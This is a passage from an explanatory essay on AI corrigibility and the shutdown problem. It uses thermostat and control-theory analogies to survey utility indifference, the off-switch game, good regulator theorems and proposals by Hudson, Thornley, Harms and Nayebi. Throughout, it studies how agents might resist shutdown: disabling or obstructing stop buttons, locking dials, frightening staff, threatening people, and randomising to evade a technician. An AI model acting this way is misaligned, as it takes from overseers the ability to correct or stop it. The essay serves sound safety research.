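
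Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, proposes a way to make nearly any goal corrigible by changing what the agent earns for accepting a correction. In his example, an agent walks toward a target tile and has to cross a tile that may trigger a request to shut down. A button off to one side disables such requests. With invented values, the choices look like this:

| Route | Response to a request | Original value | Value after the change |
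|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the target | Refuse | **10** | 10 |
| Straight to the target | Accept | 5 | **10.1** |
| By way of the button | Refuse | 8 | 8 |
| By way of the button | Accept | 8 | 8.1 |

With the original values, the agent goes straight to the target and refuses to shut down. If the designers just forbid refusal, the detour to the button becomes the best choice. Hudson instead gives the agent a reward equal to what each route would have been worth if it had refused, plus a small bonus for accepting. The agent then goes straight to the target and shuts down if asked. It has no reason to avoid requests, and because it gets the bonus for being willing to accept, it has no reason to provoke them.

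The method discourages blocking requests only if blocking lowers the agent's score, as the detour in the table does by 2 points. If the button lay on the agent's path, pressing it would not lower the score and the agent would be indifferent, so Hudson advises designers to make interference reduce the score at least slightly. The planner that ignores changes to its dial has the same weakness, since it would be indifferent between locking the dial and leaving it unlocked if locking took no time.

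### Stopping the system

Cutting the power differs from both changing the target and applying an ordinary disturbance because it sets u to zero whatever the error is. This opens the loop and leaves y = Pd, so the dial no longer has any effect and feedback no longer reduces the effect of disturbances.

Powers's gun barrel makes the difference easy to see. If the operator turns the knob until the barrel points at the deck, the motor drives it there and resists anyone who tries to lift it. If he cuts the power, the barrel falls to the deck, and the motor no longer resists anyone who lifts it. For the heater with a gain of 9, setting the dial to 0°C gives y = 0.1d, while switching the heater off gives y = d. (A heater that could only add heat would not hold the room down to 0°C on a sunny day, but one that could also cool would.)

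Hudson takes the opposite view, that shutting a system down can count as changing its goal, and that changing its goal can count as shutting it down and replacing it. He is right about a planner's incentives. Judged by a target of 20°C, an hour at 16°C and an hour with the heater off both score zero, so a planner with a reason to prevent one has a reason to prevent the other. But a sailor standing under the barrel needs to know whether the operator is about to change the system's target or shut it down.

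Designers can implement some stops as changes of target. The agent in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* does nothing once someone presses its stop button, but the paper mentions that a better design might follow a prepared shutdown routine. For the gun, this could mean lowering the barrel slowly. Such a routine needs a working motor and sensor, so it cannot replace the power switch when the loop is faulty.

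That agent also plans as if the stop button had no effect, which removes its direct reason to protect itself from the button, but an indirect reason may remain. If the agent's best plan were to threaten people until they made paperclips, the threats might work better once those people couldn't reach the button. The paper therefore adds two automatic stops, one after a fixed time and one if the agent's predicted ability to achieve its goal rises above a limit.

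Stopping an inner loop may not stop the loop above it either. If the guest unplugs the heater, the building's computer will keep turning up the dial, and it might open a vent from a warm corridor if there is one.

### Systems without a dial

The heater's rule, u = 9(20 − y), can also be written as u = 180 − 9y, which is mathematically identical but contains no 20. Suppose an engineer who has only the second formula wants firmer control and raises the 9 to 19. The room drops from 18°C to 9°C, because 180 ÷ (1 + 19) = 9. If the target had been on a separate dial set to 20, the same increase would have brought the room to 19°C. The engineer meant to change only how strongly the heater responded to temperature, but he also changed the target.

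An AI system that learns its goal may be more like the second formula. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) observes that when an agent learns from human feedback, its real goal can be said to lie in the data structures of its learning system. Developers can retrain such a system, but they have no single number to change, and retraining for a new goal may alter abilities they wanted to keep.

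A language model's instructions are something like a dial for setting its target. In Menon and colleagues' stock-trading test, several models changed their behavior when the researchers rewrote their instructions, which suggests that the target came partly from outside. Two models did not, and nobody could have predicted this just from knowing that the models accept instructions.

The lack of a dial for setting a system's goal directly is a problem for Hudson's proposal too. He lists as one of the main reasons for wanting to correct a system that it may learn the wrong goal even when the goal was specified correctly. His mathematics shows that a system with the transformed goal would accept correction, but not that training would give the system that goal. If the system learned the transformed goal wrongly, the error could affect its willingness to accept correction.

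### Whose hand is on the dial?

A thermostat follows its dial no matter who turns it, and it responds to a false sensor reading in the same way. Suppose a guest holds a lamp near the sensor so that it reads 5 degrees too high. With a gain of 9, the room cools by 4.5 degrees, exactly as if he had turned the dial down by 5. With a gain of 99, it cools by 4.95 degrees. A higher gain therefore makes the system more responsive to its operator and equally to anyone who can distort the sensor's reading.

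A planner that ignores future changes to its target has no reason to stop the user from changing it, or to protect it from accidents and sabotage. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* presents this as a trade-off in which designers have to decide whether it matters more that the system protects its target from accidents or that the user can change it.

The paper also describes an agent that avoids part of the trade-off by treating the user's corrections as evidence about what the user wants. In the grid world, this agent goes to the user as soon as possible to find out whether to collect rocks or diamonds, and it doesn't learn from a source it knows to be untrustworthy. This approach is attractive, but someone still has to give the agent a correct idea of whom to trust.

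An agent can accept one kind of change to its goal and resist others. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) studies an agent that builds cars and switches to another goal when someone presses a button. The agent still has an incentive to protect its reward function from other changes, including physical processes that might corrupt it. It resists only changes that would affect what it does. If it is building petrol cars, it has no reason to prevent a small rise in the reward for electric cars that would leave petrol cars the better choice.

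The office building can work in the same way. Suppose the computer accepts a new R only with the manager's password. Then y = 0.9R + 0.1a describes a safeguard, since the manager gets nine tenths of the change he asks for and a vandal at the dial gets one tenth. The computer is doing what its owner wants when it resists the dial, even though this frustrated the guest. But if the manager forgets his password when the heating has to go down, he can use only the dial, and the computer will cancel nine tenths of his adjustment too.

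## Must a system model the people it resists?

Only some kinds of resistance seem to require a model of a person. The office computer that cancels nine tenths of a vandal's adjustment contains no information about vandals. It turns the dial back up because the room is cold, and it would do the same if a cleaner had knocked the dial by accident. But the planner that locks the dial before its operator arrives does so only because it expects him to turn it. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed to have proved the stronger result that a successful regulator has to model whatever it regulates.

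### The good regulator theorem

One of their examples is a hunter shooting at a pheasant that flies past. The theorem concerns three sets of events:

- S contains the events in the system, such as the bird's possible paths. Each has a fixed probability.
- R contains the regulator's possible responses, such as the hunter's aim.
- Z contains the outcomes. An event in S and a response in R together determine the outcome.

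A regulator is a rule that gives the probability of each response to each event in S. It is *optimal* if it minimizes the entropy of the outcome, H(Z). Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest optimal regulators are deterministic functions of the system's state, h: S → R, so the same event always gets the same response.

Ashby's game from 1956 shows why. Suppose the system makes moves 1, 2 and 3 equally often, and the regulator can always produce *a* by answering β, α and γ. If it instead answers move 1 with β half the time and with α the other half, the outcome is *a* five times in six and *b* once in six, and the entropy is 0.65 bits. Always answering move 1 with β brings the entropy down to zero. The general proof has the same form:

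1. Suppose an optimal regulator sometimes gives two responses to the same event, and they lead to different outcomes.
2. Shifting a little probability toward the response with the likelier outcome makes the two outcomes' probabilities more unequal, which always lowers the entropy.
3. The regulator was therefore not optimal after all, so an optimal regulator's responses to any one event must all lead to the same outcome.
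4. If several responses do that, the regulator can drop all but one without affecting the outcome. This leaves one response for each event.

The last step shows that the paper's title claims too much. A regulator that chose at random among equally good responses would be just as successful, but no such mapping would describe it. Conant and Ashby acknowledged this and called such regulators unnecessarily complex.

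The larger problem is that Conant and Ashby's definition of "model" requires very little. A tortoise that withdraws into its shell whatever attacks it counts as a model of foxes and eagles if withdrawing always works best, even though it responds to both in the same way. Its response is a deterministic function of the attacker, because a constant function is still a function. Conant and Ashby nevertheless concluded that no one could still question whether the brain models its environment.

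### When a regulator does need a model

John Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, thought the original paper's title and summary might be the most misleading he had seen in mathematics. He pointed out that a regulator that copied the system's state to its output would count as a model, however complicated the system was. The proof also assumes that the regulator has perfect information about the system's state, so there is nothing left to infer.

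Wentworth first let the regulator see only evidence about the state, and had it maximize expected utility instead of minimizing entropy. The simplest optimal regulator then acts as if it had calculated the probability of each state from the evidence and used only those probabilities. But it might choose the same actions without calculating them, so this still does not show that it contains a model.

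His stronger version adds a memory. The regulator receives some evidence, stores a summary of it, receives more information later, and then acts. Wentworth proved that the summary must match the probabilities of the system's states one for one if four conditions hold:

- The regulator makes optimal decisions.
- It has to keep the early information until it decides.
- It stores as little information as it can while still deciding optimally.
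- The later information can pose many different problems. For any two sets of probabilities, at least one of these problems must have a different best answer under each.

The planner with the lockable dial illustrates the last condition. Over a ten-hour period, it gets a point for each hour the room is at 20°C. It reads the operator's calendar and works out the probability, p, that he will turn the dial down five hours into the period. Later, just before the period begins, it learns how long locking the dial would take. Leaving the dial alone earns 10 − 5p points on average. Locking it earns 10 − k points if that takes k hours, so the planner should lock the dial when p is greater than k/5.

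If locking always takes one hour, the planner only has to remember whether p is above 0.2. If it might take one, two, three or four hours, the planner has to remember which of five ranges p falls in. And if it might take any length of time up to five hours, the planner has to remember p itself.

A regulator that stores as little as possible will not distinguish between pieces of evidence that lead to the same probabilities, because they also lead to the same choices. It has to distinguish between pieces that lead to different probabilities, because the difference matters to at least one possible choice.

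Real systems do not decide optimally or store the bare minimum, so the theorem does not strictly apply to any of them. But we can still use it as a good guide, and expect a detailed model of a person when many different decisions may later depend on what that person does.

### Cancelling a steady push

The control theorists Francis and Wonham (1975), in *The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators*, studied controllers that cancel outside disturbances completely and keep doing so when the details of the system change slightly. They proved the *internal model principle*, which states that such a controller must receive feedback from the variable it regulates and must contain a copy of the dynamics that generate the disturbances, meaning the rule by which a disturbance changes from one moment to the next.

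The requirement about small changes is essential. In *Adaptation and Regulation with Signal Detection Implies Internal Model*, Sontag points out that a system that outputs zero for every input cancels every disturbance without modeling any of them.

For a constant push, the rule is that the next value equals the present one. A controller can copy this rule by storing a number that stays the same unless there is an error. Engineers call this *integral control*, because the stored number is a running total of past errors. Suppose a room would be at its target of 20°C if nothing disturbed it, but something pushes its temperature down by 4 degrees. At each step, the controller adds half of the current error to its stored correction:

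| Step | Push | Stored correction | Temperature | Error | Added to the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | 0 | 16 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | −4 | 2 | 18 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | −4 | 3 | 19 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | −4 | 3.5 | 19.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The error halves at each step and the correction approaches 4. According to *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory* (Wonham, 2018), a controller with an internal model needs only a moderate gain to remove the error completely. The controller needs no advance information about how strong the push is, or whether it comes from a cold night, a broken vent or a guest who likes cold rooms. Sontag shows that a standard model of how *E. coli* adapts to a steady concentration of a chemical also contains this kind of integrator.

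The same controller fails badly if the push changes sign at every step. The flipping controller in this table adds half the error to its correction, as before, and then reverses the correction's sign:

| Controller | Push | Temperatures |
|---|---|---|
| Integral | −4, −4, −4, −4 | 16, 18, 19, 19.5 |
| Integral | −4, +4, −4, +4 | 16, 26, 15, 25.5 |
| Flipping | −4, +4, −4, +4 | 16, 22, 19, 20.5 |
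| Flipping | −4, −4, −4, −4 | 16, 14, 15, 14.5 |

Against the alternating push, the integral controller always corrects for the previous push just as the next one arrives from the other side. The room ends up swinging between about 14.7 and 25.3 degrees, whereas with no controller it would swing only between 16 and 24. The flipping controller has the rule that the next push is the opposite of the present one built in, so it succeeds against the alternating push but fails against the pushes that the integral controller can handle. Neither controller contains any information about the source of the push.

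Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) proved in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that an observer can always *interpret* a good regulator, such as the integral controller, as having a model. The observer decides which combined states of the regulator and its environment count as success, then finds a set of these states that the combined system never leaves once it is there. The observer can then interpret each internal state of the regulator as a "belief" that the environment is in one of the states paired with that internal state in the set.

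For the integral controller, success is a room at exactly 20°C, and the set contains every case in which the correction cancels a constant push. When the stored correction is 4, the observer can say that the controller believes the push is −4. This belief is at least informative, because it changes with the correction. A doorstop also has a belief under the theorem, but that belief never changes because the doorstop has only one internal state. Virgo and colleagues contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue.

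An observer could also describe the environment as including a guest and then attribute beliefs about the guest to the controller. But the controller would have the same beliefs if a broken vent caused an equal disturbance. Virgo and colleagues acknowledge that the model belongs to the observer as much as to the system, so their theorem cannot show that a controller distinguishes people from vents.

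The integral controller also does nothing until the room has cooled to 16°C. Conant and Ashby considered control by error inferior for this reason. A center in a cow's brain makes the body produce more heat when the blood cools. Sensors in the skin detect the cold before the blood cools, so if someone blows ice-cold air past the cow, the temperature in its brain rises without falling first. To counter a disturbance before it takes effect, a system needs information about the cause, which is sometimes a person.

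### Nature and opponents

In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener distinguished two kinds of opponent. Nature may be hard to understand, but it does not change to defeat a scientist who has found out how it works. A human opponent bluffs, watches what works and changes tactics. Wiener called these the Augustinian and the Manichaean devil, after St. Augustine's view of evil as a lack of good and the Manichaeans' view of it as an active power. The pilot under anti-aircraft fire is somewhere in between, since he wants to deceive the gunner but can dodge only in limited ways.

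A steady push is a natural disturbance in this sense, even if a person causes it by leaving a window open. Someone who understood the integral controller could disturb the room much more with a push of the same strength. He could push the temperature down by 4 degrees until the controller's stored correction was nearly 4 degrees, then push it up by 4. The room would jump to almost 28°C, because the correction would now add to his push.

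The internal model principle does not cover the man in the example, because he watches the controller and decides what to do next based on how it responds. In the version Wonham proves, the outside world follows its own rule and drives the controlled system, and the system never affects the outside world in return. Wonham compares the outside world to an orchestra, and the controller and the thing it controls to "an attentive but passive audience".

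Conant and Ashby call the system the regulator's opponent, but their theorem requires its moves to have fixed or slowly changing probabilities, so it acts like a natural disturbance. This matters for their claim that randomness in the regulator is unnecessary complexity.

Suppose a robot can block one of two corridors that lead to its off switch, and has to choose before it sees which way a technician is going. If it always blocks the left corridor, she will soon learn to go right. Any other fixed pattern fails in the same way once she has worked it out. But if the robot tosses a coin each time, it stops her half the time whatever she does, and it needs no model of her to do this.

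The robot needs a model to do better than the coin. If it has learned that she goes right seven times in ten, it can block the right-hand corridor every time and stop her 70 percent of the time until she notices. To stay ahead after that, it would have to predict how she will respond to its habits.

### What capable agents must know

Conant and Ashby considered how to regulate one outcome perfectly. Since 2024, researchers have asked what an agent must know to perform well across many circumstances or goals.

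Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, studied an agent that makes a decision after learning how its surroundings have changed. They proved that if the agent does nearly as well as possible after every change in a large class, an observer can almost always use its decisions to reconstruct an approximate causal graph of everything that affects its utility. The graph becomes exact as the decisions approach the best possible.

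The method is to find the point at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose a doctor gets a point for each correct diagnosis, and an observer wants to know how common she thinks an infection is. He tells her that contaminated water has infected a random share, q, of all patients, and asks her to diagnose one patient. If she switches from "healthy" to "infected" when q reaches 0.375, she must think the patient is then equally likely to be either. If p is the share she thought were infected before the contamination, then 0.375 + 0.625p = 0.5, so p = 0.2.

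Richens and Everitt's class of changes is very demanding, because it includes changes to every variable in the environment. They also assume that the agent's decision does not affect the environment, just as a diagnosis does not change whether a patient is infected. The theorem can therefore imply that a doctor must model her patients, but it does not apply to an opponent who reacts to what the agent does. Richens and Everitt expect they could remove this assumption.

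Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, allowed the agent to affect its environment over many steps. Their agent receives goals made up of as many as n subgoals in sequence. For every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If P is the true probability that an action in one state leads to another state, an observer can estimate P from the agent's choices with an error of at most

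√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 when n is 51 and at most about 0.05 when n is 201. Agents that succeed at longer sequences must therefore contain more accurate information about the world.

The observer gets the estimate by offering the agent bets. Suppose a hospital robot often has to ask a visitor to move, and he moves with probability 0.7 each time. The observer gives the robot the goal of asking him ten times and getting either at most k successes or more than k, and the robot must choose which at the start. A robot with accurate information will choose "more than six" when k is six, but "at most seven" when k is seven. From this switch, the observer can infer that the visitor moves about seven times in ten.

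Richens and colleagues also tested the idea on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. They recovered the probabilities with a low average error, even though the agents failed completely at some goals. But they proved that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action does not need this information.

The theorem's assumptions fit people badly. The agent must see the whole state of the world, and the probabilities must never change. The visitor meets the second condition only if he never gets tired of moving. A technician who learns from the robot's behavior could also meet it if her memories counted as part of the state, but then the robot would have to see them. Every state must also be reachable from every other, which rules out a permanent shutdown.

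Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents that act partly at random and cannot see the whole state. Cifuentes acknowledges that this may demand little of the agent, though it sounds much closer to dealing with people. In his proof, the agent can meet the goals by choosing one bet and then moving at random for as long as it takes. It can succeed without noticing, because the goals concern the real state of the world, not what the agent sees. If the goals concerned only what it sees, it might not need to know the underlying world.

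Other replies address how much of the world an agent must model. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, requires only that agents do well on average, and notes that no theorem can show that an agent must distinguish states that its goals never test. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) argues that agents generally cannot be competent at every goal, and that an agent needs an accurate model only of the transitions its goals depend on.

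Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculated how much the best policy for a single reward reveals about its environment. If every environment with n states and m actions is equally likely, knowing the policy provides exactly n log m bits of information about the environment. For 20 states and five actions, this is about 46 bits, while a full description of the environment needs 1,900 separate probabilities.

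These results suggest that a capable agent needs to model only the parts of its world that affect its success, which is more believable than the idea that every capable agent contains a complete model. A delivery robot may need no information about visitors except how often they move aside. If its success regularly depended on when a technician would shut it down, it would need some information about that too.

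### Cancelling, forestalling and outwitting

Whether a system needs a model of a person depends on how it resists. Without one, it can still cancel a steady obstruction by responding to the error, as the integral controller does, or use a fixed defense, like the tortoise's shell or a strong door spring. So engineers who find no model of people inside a system cannot conclude that it will yield to people.

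To forestall a person, a system must predict what that person will do, if only very crudely. Langlois and Everitt's Sarsa agents learned to disable their off switch without an explicit model of a supervisor. They had only estimates of the reward that follows each action. These estimates contained a little information about the supervisor, but only for situations like those the agents had already encountered. To forestall a supervisor the first time, an agent would need a prediction that it could apply to a new situation.

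To outwit a person who adapts, a system has to predict how she will respond to its actions. It also needs a suitable response to what she does, as Ashby's law of requisite variety implies.

A system that models a person very well will not necessarily resist her. Richens and colleagues stress that their theorem shows that the agent's policy contains a model, not that the agent uses the model for anything in particular, such as planning. The planners in the heating example could all predict the operator equally well, yet only one would have a reason to lock the dial. Helping someone can also require a model of her, since a robot needs to predict a nurse's movements to bring her a medicine before she asks for it.

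Richens and colleagues suggest that overseers could extract an agent's model of the world and use it to make the agent safer. In principle, overseers could use the same kind of bets to find out how accurately the agent predicts its operators. This would help them judge whether the agent could forestall a shutdown, but they would need other evidence to tell whether it would try.

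## Does being goal-directed rule out accepting correction?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expect that a sufficiently capable AI would try to prevent its own shutdown, almost regardless of its goal. The online resources to their 2025 book, which *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* reprints in part, call corrigibility "anti-natural". They argue that solving a hard problem means finding plans nobody expected and "routing around obstacles" instead of giving up. A programmer's safeguard is also an obstacle whenever it makes the goal harder to reach, so the reasoning that gets a robot around a blocked corridor should also get it around a stop button.

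Yudkowsky has compared making an AI corrigible to teaching a system that 222 + 222 = 555 after it has mastered arithmetic. The system may give that answer in training, but the answer conflicts with everything else it knows about addition. Shah argues only that robustness might spread from ordinary disturbances to attempts at shutdown. Yudkowsky and Soares go further and think this spread will be very hard to prevent, and harder the more capable the AI is.

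### Three meanings of "anti-natural"

"Anti-natural" does not mean impossible, and people who use the word have meant at least three things by it.

Corrigibility conflicts with subgoals that are useful for almost any aim. An AI that wants as many titanium cubes as possible has a reason to stay switched on and to keep wanting cubes, because agents that want cubes tend to produce them. People reason the same way. Someone offered a pill that would make him enjoy murder would refuse it, even though he would have no objection to murder after taking it.

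Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out a gap in this argument. Staying on may help with one of an agent's goals but not be worth it given all of them. If the AI wants cubes but also cares about what people ask of it, it could lose more by resisting shutdown than it gains in cubes. Concluding that it would resist requires specifying its goals and how much each one counts. The AI safety researcher Max Harms gives an extreme exception, Sleepy-Bot, which gains nothing by staying on because its only goal is to switch itself off.

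The essay *Simplifying Corrigibility* uses the word differently, for a property that no straightforward ranking of end states can capture. An operator might leave a robot running because she is satisfied with it or because it deceived her, and the world might look the same a century later in both cases. In the comments, Harms replied that many goals depend on history and are still easy to train. An AI can learn to eat all the apples in a small grid world without passing close to a flag, and a robot can learn to do backflips. The essay's author answered that the robot has to learn only some kinds of backflip, whereas an AI has to avoid every kind of manipulation, including those nobody has thought of. That is a real difficulty, but it arises because manipulation takes so many forms, not because it depends on history.

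After a long conversation with Soares, Harms understands the word to describe ways of thinking. Keeping track of scarce resources and bottlenecks helps with nearly every task, so training that selects for competence also selects for this habit. An AI that considered only its immediate surroundings might be safer, but training would keep pushing it to look further. On this view, goals that require unhelpful habits of thought are possible, but hard to produce and liable to break.

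Only the claim about problem-solving rests on persistence. The claim is that the ability to reach an end despite obstacles extends to obstacles that people put there on purpose. The claim about useful subgoals depends instead on a planner that foresees its shutdown and judges it by its present goal. A thermostat is persistent but has no subgoals. The claim about end states does not depend on persistence either. Ashby's searchlight persistently holds its angle to an aircraft, which is an ongoing relation rather than an end state.

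Some commenters on *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* reject the idea that an agent maximizes the expected value of a single score. One asked why animals are so unlike such maximizers if evolution has been optimizing them for so long, and suggested that this is partly because computation always uses resources. Another replied that the theory is still the best available model of rational agents. The objection weakens the formal work more than the claim about problem-solving, because a cat will walk around a chair even if it isn't maximizing anything.

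### The button problem

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, turned this question into a small mathematical problem. They wanted an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, neither prevents nor causes the press, builds only successors that also obey the button, and otherwise pursues its normal goal.

Suppose a hospital robot has two *utility functions*, or rules for scoring outcomes. U1 gives points for deliveries, and U2 gives points for shutting down cleanly. Pressing a button switches the robot from U1 to U2. Until someone presses it, the robot uses U1 to score every outcome, including the outcome of being switched to U2. It therefore has the same reason to disable the button as the planner in the heating example had to lock its dial.

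A natural repair is to give the robot one combined score, which equals U1 if nobody presses the button and U2 if somebody does. The robot then has no reason to delete the switch from its code, but it still has a reason to care which score applies.

Let a normal day be worth 10 points under U1 and a clean shutdown c points under U2, and let the chance of a press be 50 percent. For one point of lost deliveries, the robot can obstruct the button, which cuts the chance to 10 percent, or frighten the staff, which raises it to 90 percent. The lost point matters only if nobody presses the button. With these invented figures, the expected scores are:

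| Value of shutting down (c) | Leave the button alone | Obstruct it | Frighten the staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | **8.1** | 0.9 |
| 10 | **10** | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | **18.9** |

The robot leaves the button alone only if c is between 7.75 and 10.25. If interfering lost the robot a tenth of a point instead of a whole one, c would have to be between 9.775 and 10.025. Soares and colleagues proved in general that an agent prevents the press if the value is too low and causes one if it is too high.

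Rescaling the two utilities to match, here by setting c to exactly 10, works only until the robot's prospects change. If a motor fails and the rest of the day is worth only 4 points, the robot scores more by frightening the staff (9.3) than by leaving the button alone (7). If a new motor makes the day worth 30, it scores more by obstructing the button (27.1) than by leaving it alone (20).

In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein (2024) defends deliberately giving an AI the goal of being shut down. If such an AI escaped human control, it would switch itself off, which would also warn people about what it could do. But if the AI can't reach its own shutdown button, it may misbehave until somebody presses it. Goldstein considers this objection less serious than Soares and colleagues do.

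### Making the agent indifferent

*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) describes a person who sits with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of betrayal. The AI can defeat this arrangement by taking control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong proposed making the AI indifferent to detonation, so that it would have no reason to try.

Soares and colleagues did this by adding a correction to the shutdown score. The correction is the score the agent expects under U1 if nobody presses the button, minus the score it expects under U2 if somebody does. After the motor fails, these scores are 4 and 10, so the correction is −6 and a shutdown is worth 10 − 6 = 4. With the new motor, the correction is +20 and a shutdown is worth 30. The robot's expected score is always the same whether or not somebody presses the button, so it won't give up even a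 fraction of a point to change the chance of a press.

Unfortunately, the robot won't give up a fraction of a point to stay stoppable either. Suppose it is building a fleet of trolleys, and fitting them with stop receivers would lower its U1 score from 10 to 9.9. Without the receivers, a shutdown would be a disaster, scoring −1,000 under U2, but the correction would then be 10 + 1,000 = 1,010, and the total would still be 10. The robot leaves the receivers out because the correction cancels the loss from the disaster.

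The same robot has an incentive to get its button pressed whenever it receives bad news. In an example from *Corrigibility*, an agent gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5 points. But it can build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. Its score depends only on what happens when the button isn't pressed, and with the arm in place, that happens only when the coin lands heads, so it expects 10. An agent that couldn't reach its button might instead commit to doing something destructive after every disappointment, so that people would press the button for it.

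Soares and colleagues thought a different way of calculating the agent's expectations might fix the coin problem, but they considered the trolley problem fundamental to the method. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* later constructed a safety layer whose key elements the agent has an incentive to protect. The proofs cover a large set of what the paper calls non-hostile universes. In other universes, an outside force may be strong enough to break the layer.

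### Uncertainty about the goal

An agent might accept correction because it is unsure what people want. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modeled this in 2017 as the *off-switch game*. Suppose a robot is deciding whether to reorganize a pharmacy. It estimates an 80 percent chance that the change would be worth 10 points to the pharmacist and a 20 percent chance that it would be worth −20. If it goes ahead, it expects 8 − 4 = 4 points. If it switches itself off, it gets 0. If it asks first and she vetoes the change only when it is bad, it expects 8. So it asks, and it accepts a veto because it learns about its own goal from her answer.

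The value of asking depends on how often she is right. If she makes the wrong decision a fraction e of the time, asking is worth 8 − 12e, which is more than 4 only if she errs less than a third of the time. What each side knows also matters. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) describes a result by Garber and colleagues that giving the human more information, or the assistant less, can make the assistant less inclined to wait.

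The best-known objection is the problem of *fully updated deference*. If the pharmacist errs 5 percent of the time, asking is worth 7.4 points at first. Once the robot has learned enough to be 99 percent sure that the change is good, acting is worth 9.7 and asking about 9.4, so it stops asking. This is harmless if the robot has learned what the pharmacist wants, but if its makers described the goal wrongly, it becomes certain of the wrong thing. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent built to maximize people's inner satisfaction, which studies whether opiates or stimulants work better and resists anyone who tries to stop it from drugging people.

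Defenders of the approach can answer that humans may still know things that a more intelligent agent doesn't. Parents are far cleverer than a baby, but they stop what they are doing if it cries, because the baby knows what hurts. That is true and may cover many ordinary corrections, but it doesn't help if the agent's account of what counts as hurting is wrong. Hudson similarly objects that the off-switch game assumes an AI already trying to serve a human's interests, which nobody knows how to guarantee.

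### No preference about how long to run

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a more general version of the button problem. Under six assumptions, an agent that can influence its button will prevent a press if it prefers what happens when the button stays up, and will press it if it prefers what happens when the button is pressed. Five of the assumptions are familiar principles of rational choice, such as transitivity. The sixth is that the agent doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, apart from the effects of doing so.

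Thorstad disputes this last assumption with the example of his dog, who would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when asked. The dog's preference depends on whether anyone has asked. A request to shut down can change an agent's preferences in the same way, and it is also a sign that something has gone wrong. Thorstad is right that the theorem doesn't cover such an agent. But his reply requires the agent to care about people's wishes, and corrigibility was meant as a safeguard in case the agent's makers failed to make it care. He answers that, just as a disobedient dog is far from eating its owner, an imperfectly obedient agent is far from causing a catastrophe after an emphatic warning.

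Thornley's own solution is to give the agent incomplete preferences. It prefers one history to another only if both last equally long. Having no preference between histories of different lengths is different from being indifferent between them. Someone indifferent between two jobs would switch for an extra dollar, while someone who cannot rank a career in law against one in music might not. Likewise, Thornley's agent would not extend its run to make extra deliveries, though it would still make as many as it could in the time it had.

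Cullen and colleagues trained agents of this kind in 2026, in small grid worlds where the agents collected coins and a button could prolong the game. The agents learned to choose short and long games about equally often and to collect nearly as many coins as possible in each. Thorstad objects to how many coins such agents can give up. If a short game offers one coin and a long one 99, an ordinary agent takes the long game and gets 99, while Thornley's agent averages 50. Both would get the maximum usefulness score in this research, because the researchers compare each game with the best possible game of the same length.

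The method impairs an agent's performance exactly where the agent would gain by running longer, which makes the method attractive but also imprecise. A hospital robot with a low battery runs longer if it recharges, but the method, applied strictly, would have it recharge only about half the time. Hudson adds that such an agent treats even a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as certain, so the method may not fully secure corrigibility.

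### Putting correction into the goal

Harms proposes making corrigibility the AI's only goal, because the AI might protect any second goal from correction. His agent treats itself as a possibly flawed tool and helps its *principal*, the person or group in charge, find and fix the flaws. An AI would defend most goals against change. For example, an AI that wanted 60 percent paperclips and 40 percent staples would keep both goals. But a nearly corrigible AI would let people correct its remaining flaws, so Harms thinks true corrigibility may lie in what Flint calls a basin of attraction.

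He doesn't know how wide the basin is, and he concedes that training for competence may push an agent away from it. His agent would build a biological weapon if its principal still insisted after repeated warnings, so the proposal's safety depends on the people in charge.

*Simplifying Corrigibility* takes the opposite approach and narrows corrigibility to not resisting shutdown or modification. It treats building an incorrigible successor as the same kind of disaster as steering an asteroid into the Earth, which general caution about irreversible acts should cover. This would help with the trolleys, because the indifferent robot would install the receivers if U1 itself counted an unstoppable trolley as a serious loss. But somebody would then have to define caution, which the essay admits is also an unsolved problem.

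Nayebi splits the agent's score into five parts. From most to least weight, they reward waiting for a human's approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. The weights are far enough apart that no gain in the lower-weighted parts can make up for acting without approval. Suppose the task is worth between −10 and 10 points and the weights are 43, 23, 22, 21 and 1. An agent that acts without approval changes the first part from +1 to −1 and loses 86 points, while it can gain at most 44 + 21 + 20 = 85 from telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task.

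Nayebi also proves that no single reward can make an agent corrigible in every environment of a certain kind. The proof assumes that an agent earns nothing forever once it is off, that catastrophes earn a positive reward, and that the agent can rewire its reward to a still higher value, so the assumptions already contain much of the conclusion. The five parts still add up to one number, and the agent seems to accept correction because that number is now higher when it waits.

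If the agent learns each part with a small error, the chance of a violation stays within a bound that depends on the error. The guarantee therefore depends on how accurately honesty and impact are measured, and Nayebi says these measurements still need to scale from chat-length exchanges to tasks lasting hours. The guarantee also fails if an attacker rewrites the agent. Nayebi shows that no program can decide, for every altered agent, whether it will ever misbehave, although checking a limited number of steps is feasible.

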